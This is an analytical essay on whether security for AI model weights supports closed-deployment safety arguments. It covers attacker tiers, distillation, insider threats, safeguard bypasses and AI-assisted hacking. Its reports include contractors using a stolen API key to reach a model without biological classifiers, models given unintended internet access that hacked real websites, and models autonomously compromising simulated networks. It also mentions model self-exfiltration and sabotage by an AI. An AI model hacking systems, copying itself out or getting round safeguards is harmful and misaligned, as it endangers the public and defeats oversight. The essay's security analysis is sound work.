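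How much computing power a thief needs depends on the harm they intend. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports a test in which sixteen GB300 processors produced 118 tokens a second for each user without the software's main speed-up. That is about ten million tokens a day, far more than someone planning a laboratory procedure could read. Automating AI research might take a thousand eight-processor servers, which would cost about $650 million a year to rent. Few organisations other than states and large AI companies could pay that, so if a research model leaked to hobbyists, the main risk would come from whatever else the model could do.

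Renting has practical obstacles too. Sarı could confirm availability for only 10 per cent of B300 listings, though the listings are catalogue entries and many of the rest had unknown status. Cloud companies may also check who their customers are, which might stop a lone beginner, but an experienced criminal could probably get round the checks with stolen accounts or a front company.

The skill required is a better reason to think that weak actors could not use a stolen model. Free software could run Kimi K3 from the day of its release, but engineers had prepared that software in advance, and the model's unusual design forced them to rebuild part of vLLM's memory system. Nobody publishes such software for a closed model. A thief who took only the weights would have to work out the architecture and write the code, which requires specialists.

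But only one person has to do that work. A competent thief could pass on the weights with working software and with the refusals already trained out, and the recipient would then need little more skill than an ordinary user of an open model. The thief could also train a smaller model on the stolen model's answers and share that instead, which would be less capable but run on cheaper hardware. The need for hardware and skill therefore protects well against a beginner who receives only the weights, but poorly against one who finds a packaged version or an access service run by somebody else.

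### How quickly a stolen copy loses its value

A stolen model also has to compete with models that anyone can download. By July 2026, one of these, Kimi K3, was close to leading closed models on many tests. In Moonshot AI's comparison, it scored 93.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 92.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On DeepSWE, a programming test, it scored 67.5 against Fable's 70. The gap was larger on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, where without tools it scored 43.5 against Fable's 53.3.

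By then, a thief who had stolen Fable earlier in the year would have had a much smaller advantage over the public, though probably a larger one than these scores suggest. Moonshot AI tested the closed models with their safeguards on. In one long programming test, 35 per cent of Fable's tasks triggered fallbacks, which may have lowered its score. In another, the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol blocked 10 of 80 tasks. A thief could run the same models without those interruptions. The tests also don't measure help with weapons, where an open model could lag even if it matched a closed one at programming.

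Open models may also take longer to catch up. EconoTimes reported in November that American limits on advanced computing could lengthen the time between Moonshot AI's releases from six months to twelve or more. Weights stolen from an American developer would then stay ahead of open models for longer, and Chinese developers would have more reason to want them.

Only some of a stolen model's abilities become less dangerous over time. Its skill at finding software flaws becomes less useful as defenders use newer models to repair the same flaws. But a reliable method for making a known pathogen works as well after five years as on the first day. If open models still cannot provide such a method when the stolen copy spreads, perhaps because their developers filtered the relevant material out of the training data, an old copy could be as dangerous to the public as a new one.

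A state has the most reason to keep a stolen model to itself while that model is ahead of all others, and may guard it less carefully once newer models overtake it. A copy is therefore more likely to reach beginners late than early. This delay gives defenders time to prepare for cyberattacks, which supports the view that moderate security is enough. The delay helps much less against known biological weapons, unless governments use the time to build defences such as vaccines and better detection.

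### Copying a model through its answers

Some actors can get much of what they want without theft by distillation, which means using a stronger model's answers to train their own. CNAS describes several ways to do this. A developer can collect solved problems for its model to imitate, or trick the stronger model into revealing the reasoning that its maker normally hides. It can also have the stronger model clean the training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems so that the weaker model learns which strategies work. Companies often distil their own models into smaller ones, and some sell tools that let customers do it.

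On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory warning of distillation by Chinese companies. According to SecureWorld, the agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models without permission since at least late 2024. They also alleged that Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day as lacking any factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

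The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that they gave no direct evidence that the government directed them. A company may therefore be able to use distillation to get what it could otherwise get only with an intelligence service's help.

Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that these exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At about four bytes a token, that is 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes of text, and the upper figure is about the size of Kimi K3's weights. A cap on outgoing data doesn't prevent this kind of collection, because the answers are the product the developer sells.

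CNAS also compares these figures with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used for one stage of training its R1 model. It says that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude", although by its own numbers a third would be about 8 to 21 times as large. That is still a lot of training data, but it doesn't show how much the companies' models improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, at hundreds of millions of dollars a run.

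Distillation is probably an imperfect substitute for theft. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in April that distilled copies do not reproduce American models' full capabilities, but that their makers can strip out the safeguards. The gap should vary by capability. A service with good classifiers blocks requests for instructions on making a pathogen, so a distiller collects few such answers. But the service helps customers write and debug software, and training on those answers can give a copy skills that are also useful for cyberattacks and AI research.

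Distilling a frontier model takes a strong model to start from, a data centre and a skilled team, so a hobbyist cannot do it. A company that has all three can distil one and publish the result. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, and if the agencies are right about how the company trained it, everyone who can rent eight processors gained access to some of Fable's ability without anyone having to steal Fable's weights.

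Weight security alone therefore doesn't exclude an actor who can distil the model or download someone else's distilled copy. Moving from SL3 to SL4 would still deny a state whatever it can't extract through the product, but the developer also needs to defend the service. The agencies recommend checking customers' identities, looking for coordinated accounts and giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them.

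These defences have gaps. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon receives the request and promises not to share the customer's inputs or the model's outputs with Anthropic. CNAS points out that Anthropic may therefore see little of that traffic. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that companies can buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct collection. A developer whose argument requires keeping a capability from a foreign AI company would need to show that it can detect copying through all these channels, including those it doesn't run.

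## Where insiders fit in the attacker tiers

Unlike hackers and distillers, who start outside the developer's systems, an insider such as an employee, contractor or supplier already has access that the developer granted. RAND places insiders in OC3 alongside criminal syndicates, even though a disgruntled employee has far less money and manpower than a syndicate.

RAND put the measures against syndicates and insiders into the same benchmark, SL3, because stopping either takes about the same investment. The measures only partly overlap. A better firewall does nothing to stop an employee with a valid login, and requiring colleagues to approve each other's access does little to stop a hacker who has found a flaw in the server software. But limiting employees' access helps against both, because a hacker who takes over an employee's laptop can do whatever that employee can do.

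RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer therefore can't infer from reaching SL2 that its own staff would fail to take the weights. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and that defending against them deserves significant effort.

The grouping is useful for planning a security budget but less useful for a closed-deployment argument, which depends on who could steal the weights and what they would do next. Insiders are also an exception to the rule that each tier can do whatever the tiers below it can. An OC2 hacker has attack tools and the skill to use them, and a disgruntled employee may have neither. Yet an engineer whose job includes moving weights between data centres starts with access that an OC4 operation might spend a year trying to get. RAND's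 scores don't show this difference, because a high OC3 score can describe an employee on one route and a syndicate on another.

### Resources and access

For several kinds of insider, the grid below separates the access they start with from the resources behind them.

| Whose resources they use | Can use internal tools or models, but can't reach the weights | Can reach the weights, or can request access | Can change the controls or overrule the people who run them |
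|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | Disgruntled employee; careless contractor | Privileged engineer | Administrator of the access system |
| A company's or a state's | Employee in an ordinary job whom a state has recruited or coerced | Engineer whom a state has recruited or coerced | Chief executive |

The careless contractor means no harm, but someone else could steal and use the contractor's login. The attacker tier therefore depends on the thief's resources. If the thief is a foreign intelligence service, the contractor's access belongs in the lower row.

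An employee working for a state appears twice because the state can choose whom to approach. It might recruit an engineer who handles weights, or settle for someone in an ordinary job who can describe the building and introduce colleagues. RAND treats such recruitment as an attack method, and its list of routes to the weights includes bribery, extortion, getting the attacker's own candidate hired, leverage over the company, and access that the company itself approves. A state that bribes an engineer is still running an OC4 or OC5 operation, which SL3 does not aim to stop. A developer's claim that SL3 protects against insiders therefore covers at most the upper row.

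The chief executive has the company's money and staff as well as authority over its security team. RAND's tiers have no obvious place for such a person.

Insiders also weaken Google's argument for SL2+ at its weapons threshold, which is that people who need a model's help to make weapons are bad at stealing it. A disgruntled employee may have very few resources and still count as an OC3 attacker. A software engineer with $5,000 and no training in biology could gain a great deal from the model and might also be able to copy it.

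A developer can reply that few people have such access and almost none of them want to commit mass murder. This is reasonable for a small group. If 200 people can reach the weights, and each has a one in 100,000 chance each year (an invented figure) of wanting to use them for an attack, the chance that any of them does is about 0.2 per cent a year. The reply is weaker for employees who want money or revenge, because they might sell or publish the weights without planning an attack themselves, and the weights could then reach people who are planning one.

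### What staff have taken

Court cases give some idea of how insiders at AI companies behave. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of files before leaving to start a company that Uber later bought. He pleaded guilty in 2020 to one count of trade-secret theft, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began serving his sentence.

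Linwei Ding worked on software for Google's AI data centres. According to prosecutors, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022. He pasted material into a note-taking app on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. When Google questioned him about a later upload, he assured the company in writing that he had deleted the files. Google found the earlier uploads only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

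Ding's case also shows that a company may struggle to tell which row of the grid an employee belongs in. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, but that government need not have recruited the thief. An ambitious engineer with a start-up and an engineer working for an intelligence service may look much the same to an employer until late in the investigation.

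Both men took documents and designs, not model weights. Documents and designs are small, while a frontier model's weights are too large to fit in a note-taking app. Their size makes weights easier to protect from ordinary staff than know-how, which participants in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought attackers of every tier could feasibly obtain through people. Technical controls alone won't stop an employee from revealing too much at a conference or a party.

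The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people know all of it. It recommends formal insider-threat programmes from level 3 of its scale for know-how, and vetting to government standards at levels 4 and 5. It also accepts that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. Such a company would be assuming that an employee who leaves knowing its methods does less damage than a stolen model.

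The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both seem to have come from people with authorised access, or from somebody close to them. This is some evidence against the idea that weights are stolen mainly by hacking. But two cases are too few to support a general rule, and neither developer was trying to guard its model as closely as a closed service does.

### The insiders that ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers "internal employees", but a footnote narrows this. Anthropic promises robust controls against "basic" insider risk, which comes from people who have no access to systems that process model weights. The standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access, and insiders working for a state. It therefore covers only the upper left cell of the grid.

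The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because the definition depends only on access. An expert hacker in the sales department counts as a basic insider, while a junior engineer who is allowed to request an hour's access to the weights counts as a sophisticated one. Anthropic's staff reach the weights by requesting temporary access, so the standard doesn't cover theft by anyone eligible to request it. Requiring a second person's approval still makes theft harder for these staff. But Anthropic doesn't claim that this would stop them, and a safety argument can rely only on what the developer is prepared to claim.

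Until May 2025, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May, eight days before announcing that it was applying ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. On its website, Anthropic describes the change as a "minor revision" to a footnote.

In the policy's changelog, Anthropic gives a reason for each of the two capabilities that then required ASL-3 security. For weapons, it argued that large numbers of users matter more than a few thieves. For models able to do an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic thought the threat was sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

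Critics doubted that the revision was minor. Anthropic had not said how many employees could get access to "systems that process model weights", and if the phrase covered most technical staff, the exclusion was large. They also pointed out that criminal groups commonly break in by hacking employees and using their access, so a company that isn't robust against its employees may not be robust against these groups, even though Anthropic promises strong protection against organised cybercrime under ASL-3. Commentators have also disagreed over whether "insider" includes people at cloud companies who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights.

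The timing led some critics to suspect that Anthropic had been about to miss its old standard. They acknowledged other explanations, such as temporary measures that met the standard but cost too much to keep. Outsiders cannot tell from what the company has published which explanation is right.

Anthropic's reason about weapons is good for an employee who keeps the weights but weak for one who publishes them, because a single post on a public forum could give large numbers of people the unguarded access that Anthropic says it fears. The reason about AI research is less convincing now than it was at the time. Critics objected then that a model able to replace junior researchers could speed up a rival's work considerably if someone stole it. Anthropic now recommends that developers of models that automate research protect them against theft by teams backed by top-tier states. That recommendation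 applies at a higher threshold, so Anthropic has not contradicted itself, but it now treats theft as a central part of the danger.

ASL-3 is weaker against insiders than RAND's SL3, which aims to stop disgruntled employees whether or not they have access to the weights. Anthropic can use ASL-3 to support a safety argument about outside criminals, but it needs further evidence to extend that argument to its own engineers.

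### Google's two positions on insiders

Google's SL2+ adds measures against insiders, such as vetting and a dedicated insider-risk team. But Google doesn't specify which insiders, so it is unclear whether SL2+ is meant to stop an engineer with direct access to the weights or only an employee who goes looking for them.

In the same framework, however, Google finds that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, "effectively" address insider misuse at its weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds. It concludes that it needs no further measures for now.

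The two positions are compatible if they concern different acts. SL2+ is about people who steal or tamper with the weights, and the finding about baseline controls is about people who misuse a model inside the company. But Google publishes little to support the finding, and its framework requires a review of misuse safeguards only before external release. If a model reaches Google's weapons threshold and is used only internally, the case that staff won't misuse it depends on those baseline controls.

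### Misuse without theft

A closed-deployment argument assumes that everyone who uses the model goes through the service's safeguards, but staff often don't. They may need a version without refusals to measure what the model can do, or a tool without classifiers to test the classifiers. An insider who uses either for an attack defeats the argument without stealing the weights.

The condition from the start of this discussion therefore needs a second part. U is the set of people who could do the harm with the model, and T*(N) is the set who could end up with stolen weights at security level N. Let I be the set of people who can use a version with weaker safeguards. The argument requires

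T*(N) ∩ U = ∅ and I ∩ U = ∅

Moving from SL3 to SL5 might shrink I as a side effect, because it restricts access generally. But RAND designed its levels to prevent copying of the weights, and a developer could secure them very well while letting thousands of people use an unguarded model.

Something like this happened at Anthropic, whose contractors rate and test its models on what it calls human feedback platforms. Citing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, The Next Web reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, and without logs the traffic never reached Anthropic's reviewers.

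Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many could not have screened out even the less capable weapon-makers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic wrote that such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026.

In April an outsider tipped off Anthropic about a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They were using models, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, for things outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks the contractors could use Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took weights or customer data or breached the company's core networks.

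Press reports from the same month may describe the same incident, though the details differ and Anthropic's account neither confirms this nor rules it out. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg reported that a group had been using Mythos Preview since its release, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the group used the contractor's credentials, and that Anthropic saw no sign of activity beyond the vendor's systems. If this is the same incident, one contractor's access let several unvetted people use the model.

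Anthropic's weight security held, but the closed-deployment argument failed because some people were using capable models without the safeguards it relied on. The risk depends heavily on how many people have such access. If one person in 100,000 would try to use an unguarded model for an attack (again an invented rate), a group of 500 staff has about a 0.5 per cent chance of containing such a person, and a group of 50,000 has about a 39 per cent chance.

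Anthropic found little sign of actual harm. It had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during the eleven months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

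That is fairly reassuring about the past, although staff read only a small fraction of the transcripts and relied on a model to choose most of them. It is less reassuring about the argument, because Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low, and it now thinks other problems of this kind are more likely to exist. Google's confidence in its baseline controls may be justified, but Anthropic's experience is a reason to want evidence for it, especially about contractors.

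Insiders could weaken the safeguards in other ways. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from certain classifier blocks, and an employee who can grant exemptions could give one to an accomplice. An employee might also retrain a model to remove its refusals. Staff can sometimes use models that no customer can. Anthropic's August report describes one, Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5 model and has no planned release.

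### Which controls stop which insiders

Vetting is most useful against a state that tries to get its own candidate hired. Before the person has any access, a background check may reveal a false employment history or an undisclosed tie to a foreign institution. Vetting is much less useful against someone who becomes angry after five years in the job, or whose family a state later threatens. The company also has to check everyone who gets access, including vendors' employees. Companies can't easily match government vetting, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures at their two highest security levels may need government help.

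Limits on access work differently, by reducing the number of people who can reach the weights. Suppose an outsider has a one in 1,000 chance each year of recruiting, coercing or hacking any given person with access. The chance that the outsider succeeds with at least one of them is about 18 per cent a year if 200 people have access, and about 2 per cent if 20 do. RAND's SL3 benchmark also calls for software that lets staff work with a model without being able to copy it easily, so a company can remove many people's access to the weights without stopping their research.

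Two-person authorisation is meant to guard against the privileged engineer. With the same invented odds, and if the outsider's success with one person is independent of success with the others, the chance of compromising at least two people is about 1.7 per cent out of 200 and about 0.02 per cent out of 20. Even then, the theft works only if one of the two can approve the other's request, which is less likely if the company picks the approver at random.

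In practice the gain is probably smaller. A state that knows about the rule will try to recruit two people, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading the code the engineer plans to run. The rule also doesn't stop contractors from misusing an internal model, since they never ask for the weights.

For those contractors, the main control is monitoring. If the company records what staff ask its models and what data they move, it can catch someone who spends weeks on a weapons project. It has less time to catch someone who copies the weights all at once, unless it also limits how fast data can leave. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes automatic detection of unusual activity and telling employees that the company monitors their dealings with the weights, which may deter some of them. SL4 adds hardware protection for the logs, which makes it harder for an administrator to erase the evidence.

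Monitoring fails if nobody looks at the records or if the records don't exist. Google could trace Ding's uploads, but it had no reason to search for them until months after he made them. Anthropic had no logs of its contractors' traffic in its review systems, and it learned about the stolen API key from an outsider. A similar lapse involved models instead of people. thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic gave models unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, during which they hacked real websites three times. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review.

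Anthropic plans much more thorough monitoring once its models can automate research. It would keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. This should help with the volume, since no team could read 133 million exchanges. But better analysis can't find activity that was never logged, and the contractors' traffic went unseen because one wrong setting had switched off the logs.

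Google says these security measures also address the threat of a model copying itself out, though it notes that RAND did not design its framework for that case.

### People who can change the controls

A chief executive can replace the head of security, drop the two-person rule, or order the security team to grant an exception. Vetting doesn't help much either, because the people who would run the check work for the chief executive.

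At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that a developer argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use the developer's models to become much more capable of causing a catastrophe. The argument must cover internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and people who modify a model without permission. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, along with separation of duties, controls or monitoring strong enough to bind employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO".

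The policy doesn't explain why the recommendation starts at that threshold. A plausible reason is that staff would no longer be a check on the chief executive once AI systems do the research. Today, a chief executive who wanted to use the company's models for something terrible would need help from many employees, and some of them would refuse or tell someone. With AI systems doing the research, the executive may need only a few people with the right permissions.

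Anthropic's plan for itself includes outside review of its risk reports but no promise that the controls will bind the chief executive. Currently, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

Some existing arrangements would still make misconduct by company leaders harder to hide. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Staff can report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive.

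A stronger control would put part of the decision beyond the chief executive's reach. For example, the company could require a board member or an outside auditor to approve any use of a highly capable model without safeguards, and enforce that requirement in hardware that its own administrators can't alter alone. Of RAND's security levels, SL5 comes closest because it requires supervision of everyone who accesses the weights. But if the supervisors report to the chief executive, they may do as they are told. A developer that wants its safety argument to cover its own leadership therefore has to show who could refuse the chief executive's order and keep their job.

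## Whether AI is moving weaker attackers into higher tiers

Insiders can be dangerous with little money because their employer has already given them access, and AI may now let outsiders do more with little money too. RAND ranks attackers mainly by people, time and budget, and AI can do some of the work that used to need skilled people. A small group that uses AI well could therefore do more than RAND's ranking would suggest, and a developer that chose SL3 to keep out criminals might no longer be protected from them.

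### A syndicate that replaces staff with AI

A syndicate of ten hackers that spends six months on one target has 60 person-months of labour, which puts it in OC3. An OC4 operation can have 100 people for a year, or 1,200 person-months. Suppose 80 of those people work at computers, looking for software flaws, writing tools and sorting stolen data. The other 20 recruit the target's employees, get into buildings and tamper with equipment on its way to the data centre.

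The 80 provide 960 person-months. If AI lets each of the syndicate's 10 hackers do the work of 16, their 6 months of work also comes to 960 person-months, so the syndicate can do about as much keyboard work as the OC4 operation could without AI. It still has nobody to do the work of the other 20, and no state to give it legal cover or intercept communications.

These numbers are invented, and they overstate what the syndicate could do. Sixteen times as much routine work does not replace one exceptional hacker, and some stages of an attack consist mostly of waiting. But the syndicate could defeat SL3 without matching a whole OC4 operation if it found one way in that SL3 leaves open, such as one of the eight routes on which RAND scored only OC4 or OC5 attackers above the minimum. If any of the eight depend mainly on finding software flaws, AI could open them to a syndicate. AI would help much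 less with an armed break-in, which Nevo lists among the physical routes.

States can use the same models. If AI halved the staff that an OC4 operation needed, a leading state could mount twice as many each year, so it could attack an AI company that ranked lower on its list of targets. A developer at SL4 therefore also has to consider how AI changes the threat over time.

### Campaigns by one person or a few

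Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users responsible included a lone activist, affiliates of an extortion group and an espionage operator linked to the Russian state. Each ran a campaign against many victims, which Anthropic believes would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic concludes that criminals now differ from state groups mainly in intent rather than sophistication.

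The activist, working alone, tracked 42 targets connected with European politics and got into at least 14. The activist also built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen records. A single attacker matches OC2 in staffing, but the campaign looks more like the work of an OC3 group. A separate group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. One of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month.

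Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it can describe only the misuse it caught. Nobody can rerun the campaigns without AI to see how far the same people would have got. Humans still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and in several of the most serious breaches they directed every step.

The intrusions also relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. RAND's first two security levels already address many of these. AI seems to have increased the number of poorly defended victims that one person can attack, but a closed-deployment argument depends much more on whether AI helps that person defeat a well-defended one.

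All the cyber cases were network intrusions, so they are little evidence of whether the same people could enter a guarded data centre, recruit its staff or tamper with its hardware supply.

In the case closest to model theft, a Russian-speaking criminal actor stole access keys for several AI providers from a vendor, then attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days. It was trying to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed. This is some evidence that a developer can still keep out criminals who use AI. However, the actor wanted to use the model and may not have been after its weights. Also, none of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and criminals with better models might do better.

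### Finding flaws in software

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, this stronger model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and found a working attack the next morning. In one experiment on known browser flaws, it produced 181 working attacks, while the previous model, Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts.

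ASL-3 does not require protection against the few non-state groups able to build new attacks on unknown flaws. This exclusion is easier to justify while that skill is scarce. If untrained people can get the skill from a model, many more groups may have it, though they still won't have a state's other resources.

A syndicate (OC3) could afford the search. A thousand runs on one operating system cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws. That cost is up to twice an OC2 attacker's budget but at most a fiftieth of an OC3 group's.

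Carlini and colleagues tested how well the model could find and exploit software flaws, often in programs whose source code is public. A thief needs such flaws but also has to reach the right machine, stay unnoticed and get the weights out. In one test, the model found a flaw in the kind of software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, but could not turn it into a working attack. A thief inside a shared data centre might have to get past similar software. The tests did not cover getting past guards, bribing employees or compromising hardware suppliers.

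### Taking over a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well models can link many attack steps together. It built a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, or about 20 hours of work for a person. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts in April. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten and also solved a second network that the first version had failed to solve. Both networks were small and undefended, and the testers gave the model its initial access.

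The institute then built a network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An OC3 group could buy nearly 6,000 such runs with its whole $1 million.

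The test was still easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, found that the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

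The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a criminal using the public service could not simply do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A criminal's effective tier therefore depends partly on how well developers guard their services. That protection disappears if someone steals such a model, or if a developer publishes one that is as good at hacking.

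Of RAND's 38 attack routes, 15 involve physical access, human intelligence or the supply chain, and tests on simulated networks cover few, if any, of those 15. AI could help a syndicate choose which employee to approach, but someone still has to persuade that employee. The evidence that AI is moving weaker attackers into higher tiers is therefore fairly strong for attacks over a network and weak for the rest.

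### Defenders with the same models

Developers can use AI to find flaws in their own software before a thief does. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on its programme for defenders, reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software.

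In an exercise closer to what an AI developer would need, staff at the UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks using leading models to look for security flaws in a test version of their own research platform. They found and fixed several real flaws, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

Finding a flaw only helps once somebody fixes it. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and they had patched 75. Anthropic expected more patches soon because most of the usual 90-day disclosure period remained, and its count probably missed some patches that maintainers hadn't announced. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

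Companies can patch flaws faster when they repair their own code. Anthropic's customers used a new tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. An AI developer can also repair the code it writes, and it can search that code for flaws with a model it has not yet released. But it also runs a great deal of software written by others, and has to wait for them to repair it.

How quickly a developer fixes flaws matters because attackers and defenders with the same model will tend to find the same ones. Suppose the model can find 100 flaws in a developer's systems, and the developer has fixed 90 by the time a syndicate looks. Ten remain, and the syndicate may need only one or two. If the developer fixes all 100 first, the syndicate gains little from using AI to look for flaws.

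Nevo expects defenders to adopt AI more slowly than attackers, because defenders need evaluations, approvals and coordination before they change important systems. Carlini and colleagues think defenders will benefit more in the long run, but attackers may have the advantage at first. These views are compatible, and the early period matters for a developer that relies on a closed deployment, because its weights could be stolen then even if software later becomes much safer.

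AI can also make detection less useful. The espionage operator in Anthropic's September report had AI rebuild its tools whenever security products recognised them, so each detection did little to hinder it. This will hurt a developer that relies on spotting known tools more than one that limits what an intruder can reach.

### Tying the security level to a date

RAND's 2024 definition of an OC3 operation compares it to the work of ten professionals but doesn't specify which AI models they have. If they have none, a syndicate with good models may now belong in OC4, and a developer could meet SL3 as RAND defined it without being able to stop syndicates. If they have the latest models, the syndicate stays in OC3, but stopping it probably takes more measures than it did in 2024. In either case, a developer's claim to meet SL3 doesn't by itself establish that its security would stop a syndicate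 today.

The condition for a closed-deployment argument therefore needs a date. Let T*(N, t) be the set of actors who could end up with the weights at security level N and time t, using the best models they can get. U is still the set of actors who could do the harm with the stolen model. The argument requires

T*(N, t) ∩ U = ∅

for as long as the developer relies on it. T* can grow over time while N stays the same, and it can shrink if the developer's own use of AI improves its defences.

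The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold in 18 months. The institute warns that the trend is not a forecast, and a 14-fold increase in task length would not make an attacker 14 times as likely to steal the weights. Still, a developer that needs 18 months to build stronger security should plan for the attackers it expects at the end of that time.

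An annual review alone would probably be too slow, so a developer could also recheck its security level whenever a model does much better on cyber tests or someone publishes an open model with abilities that previously existed only behind safeguards. The developer should go by measured ability rather than model names, since the newer version of Mythos Preview did much better than the first under the same name. Other research can also weaken a protection. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model about 16-fold with little loss of ability, which suggests that limits on outgoing data protect weights less than many people have assumed.

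A model's own cyber ability can raise the security level needed to protect it. Suppose a developer needs SL3 because syndicates could use its model to make a biological weapon. If syndicates can also get past the service's cyber safeguards and use the model to break into the developer's systems, SL3 may no longer be enough, even though the model's knowledge of biology hasn't changed. Google DeepMind recommends SL2+ at its cyber threshold because society may adapt, but a model that reaches the threshold could help attackers defeat SL2+.

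An unreleased model doesn't make outside attackers more capable until they get access to it. But once thieves have a copy, they can run it without safeguards and use it to attack other developers, or to target the same developer's next model.

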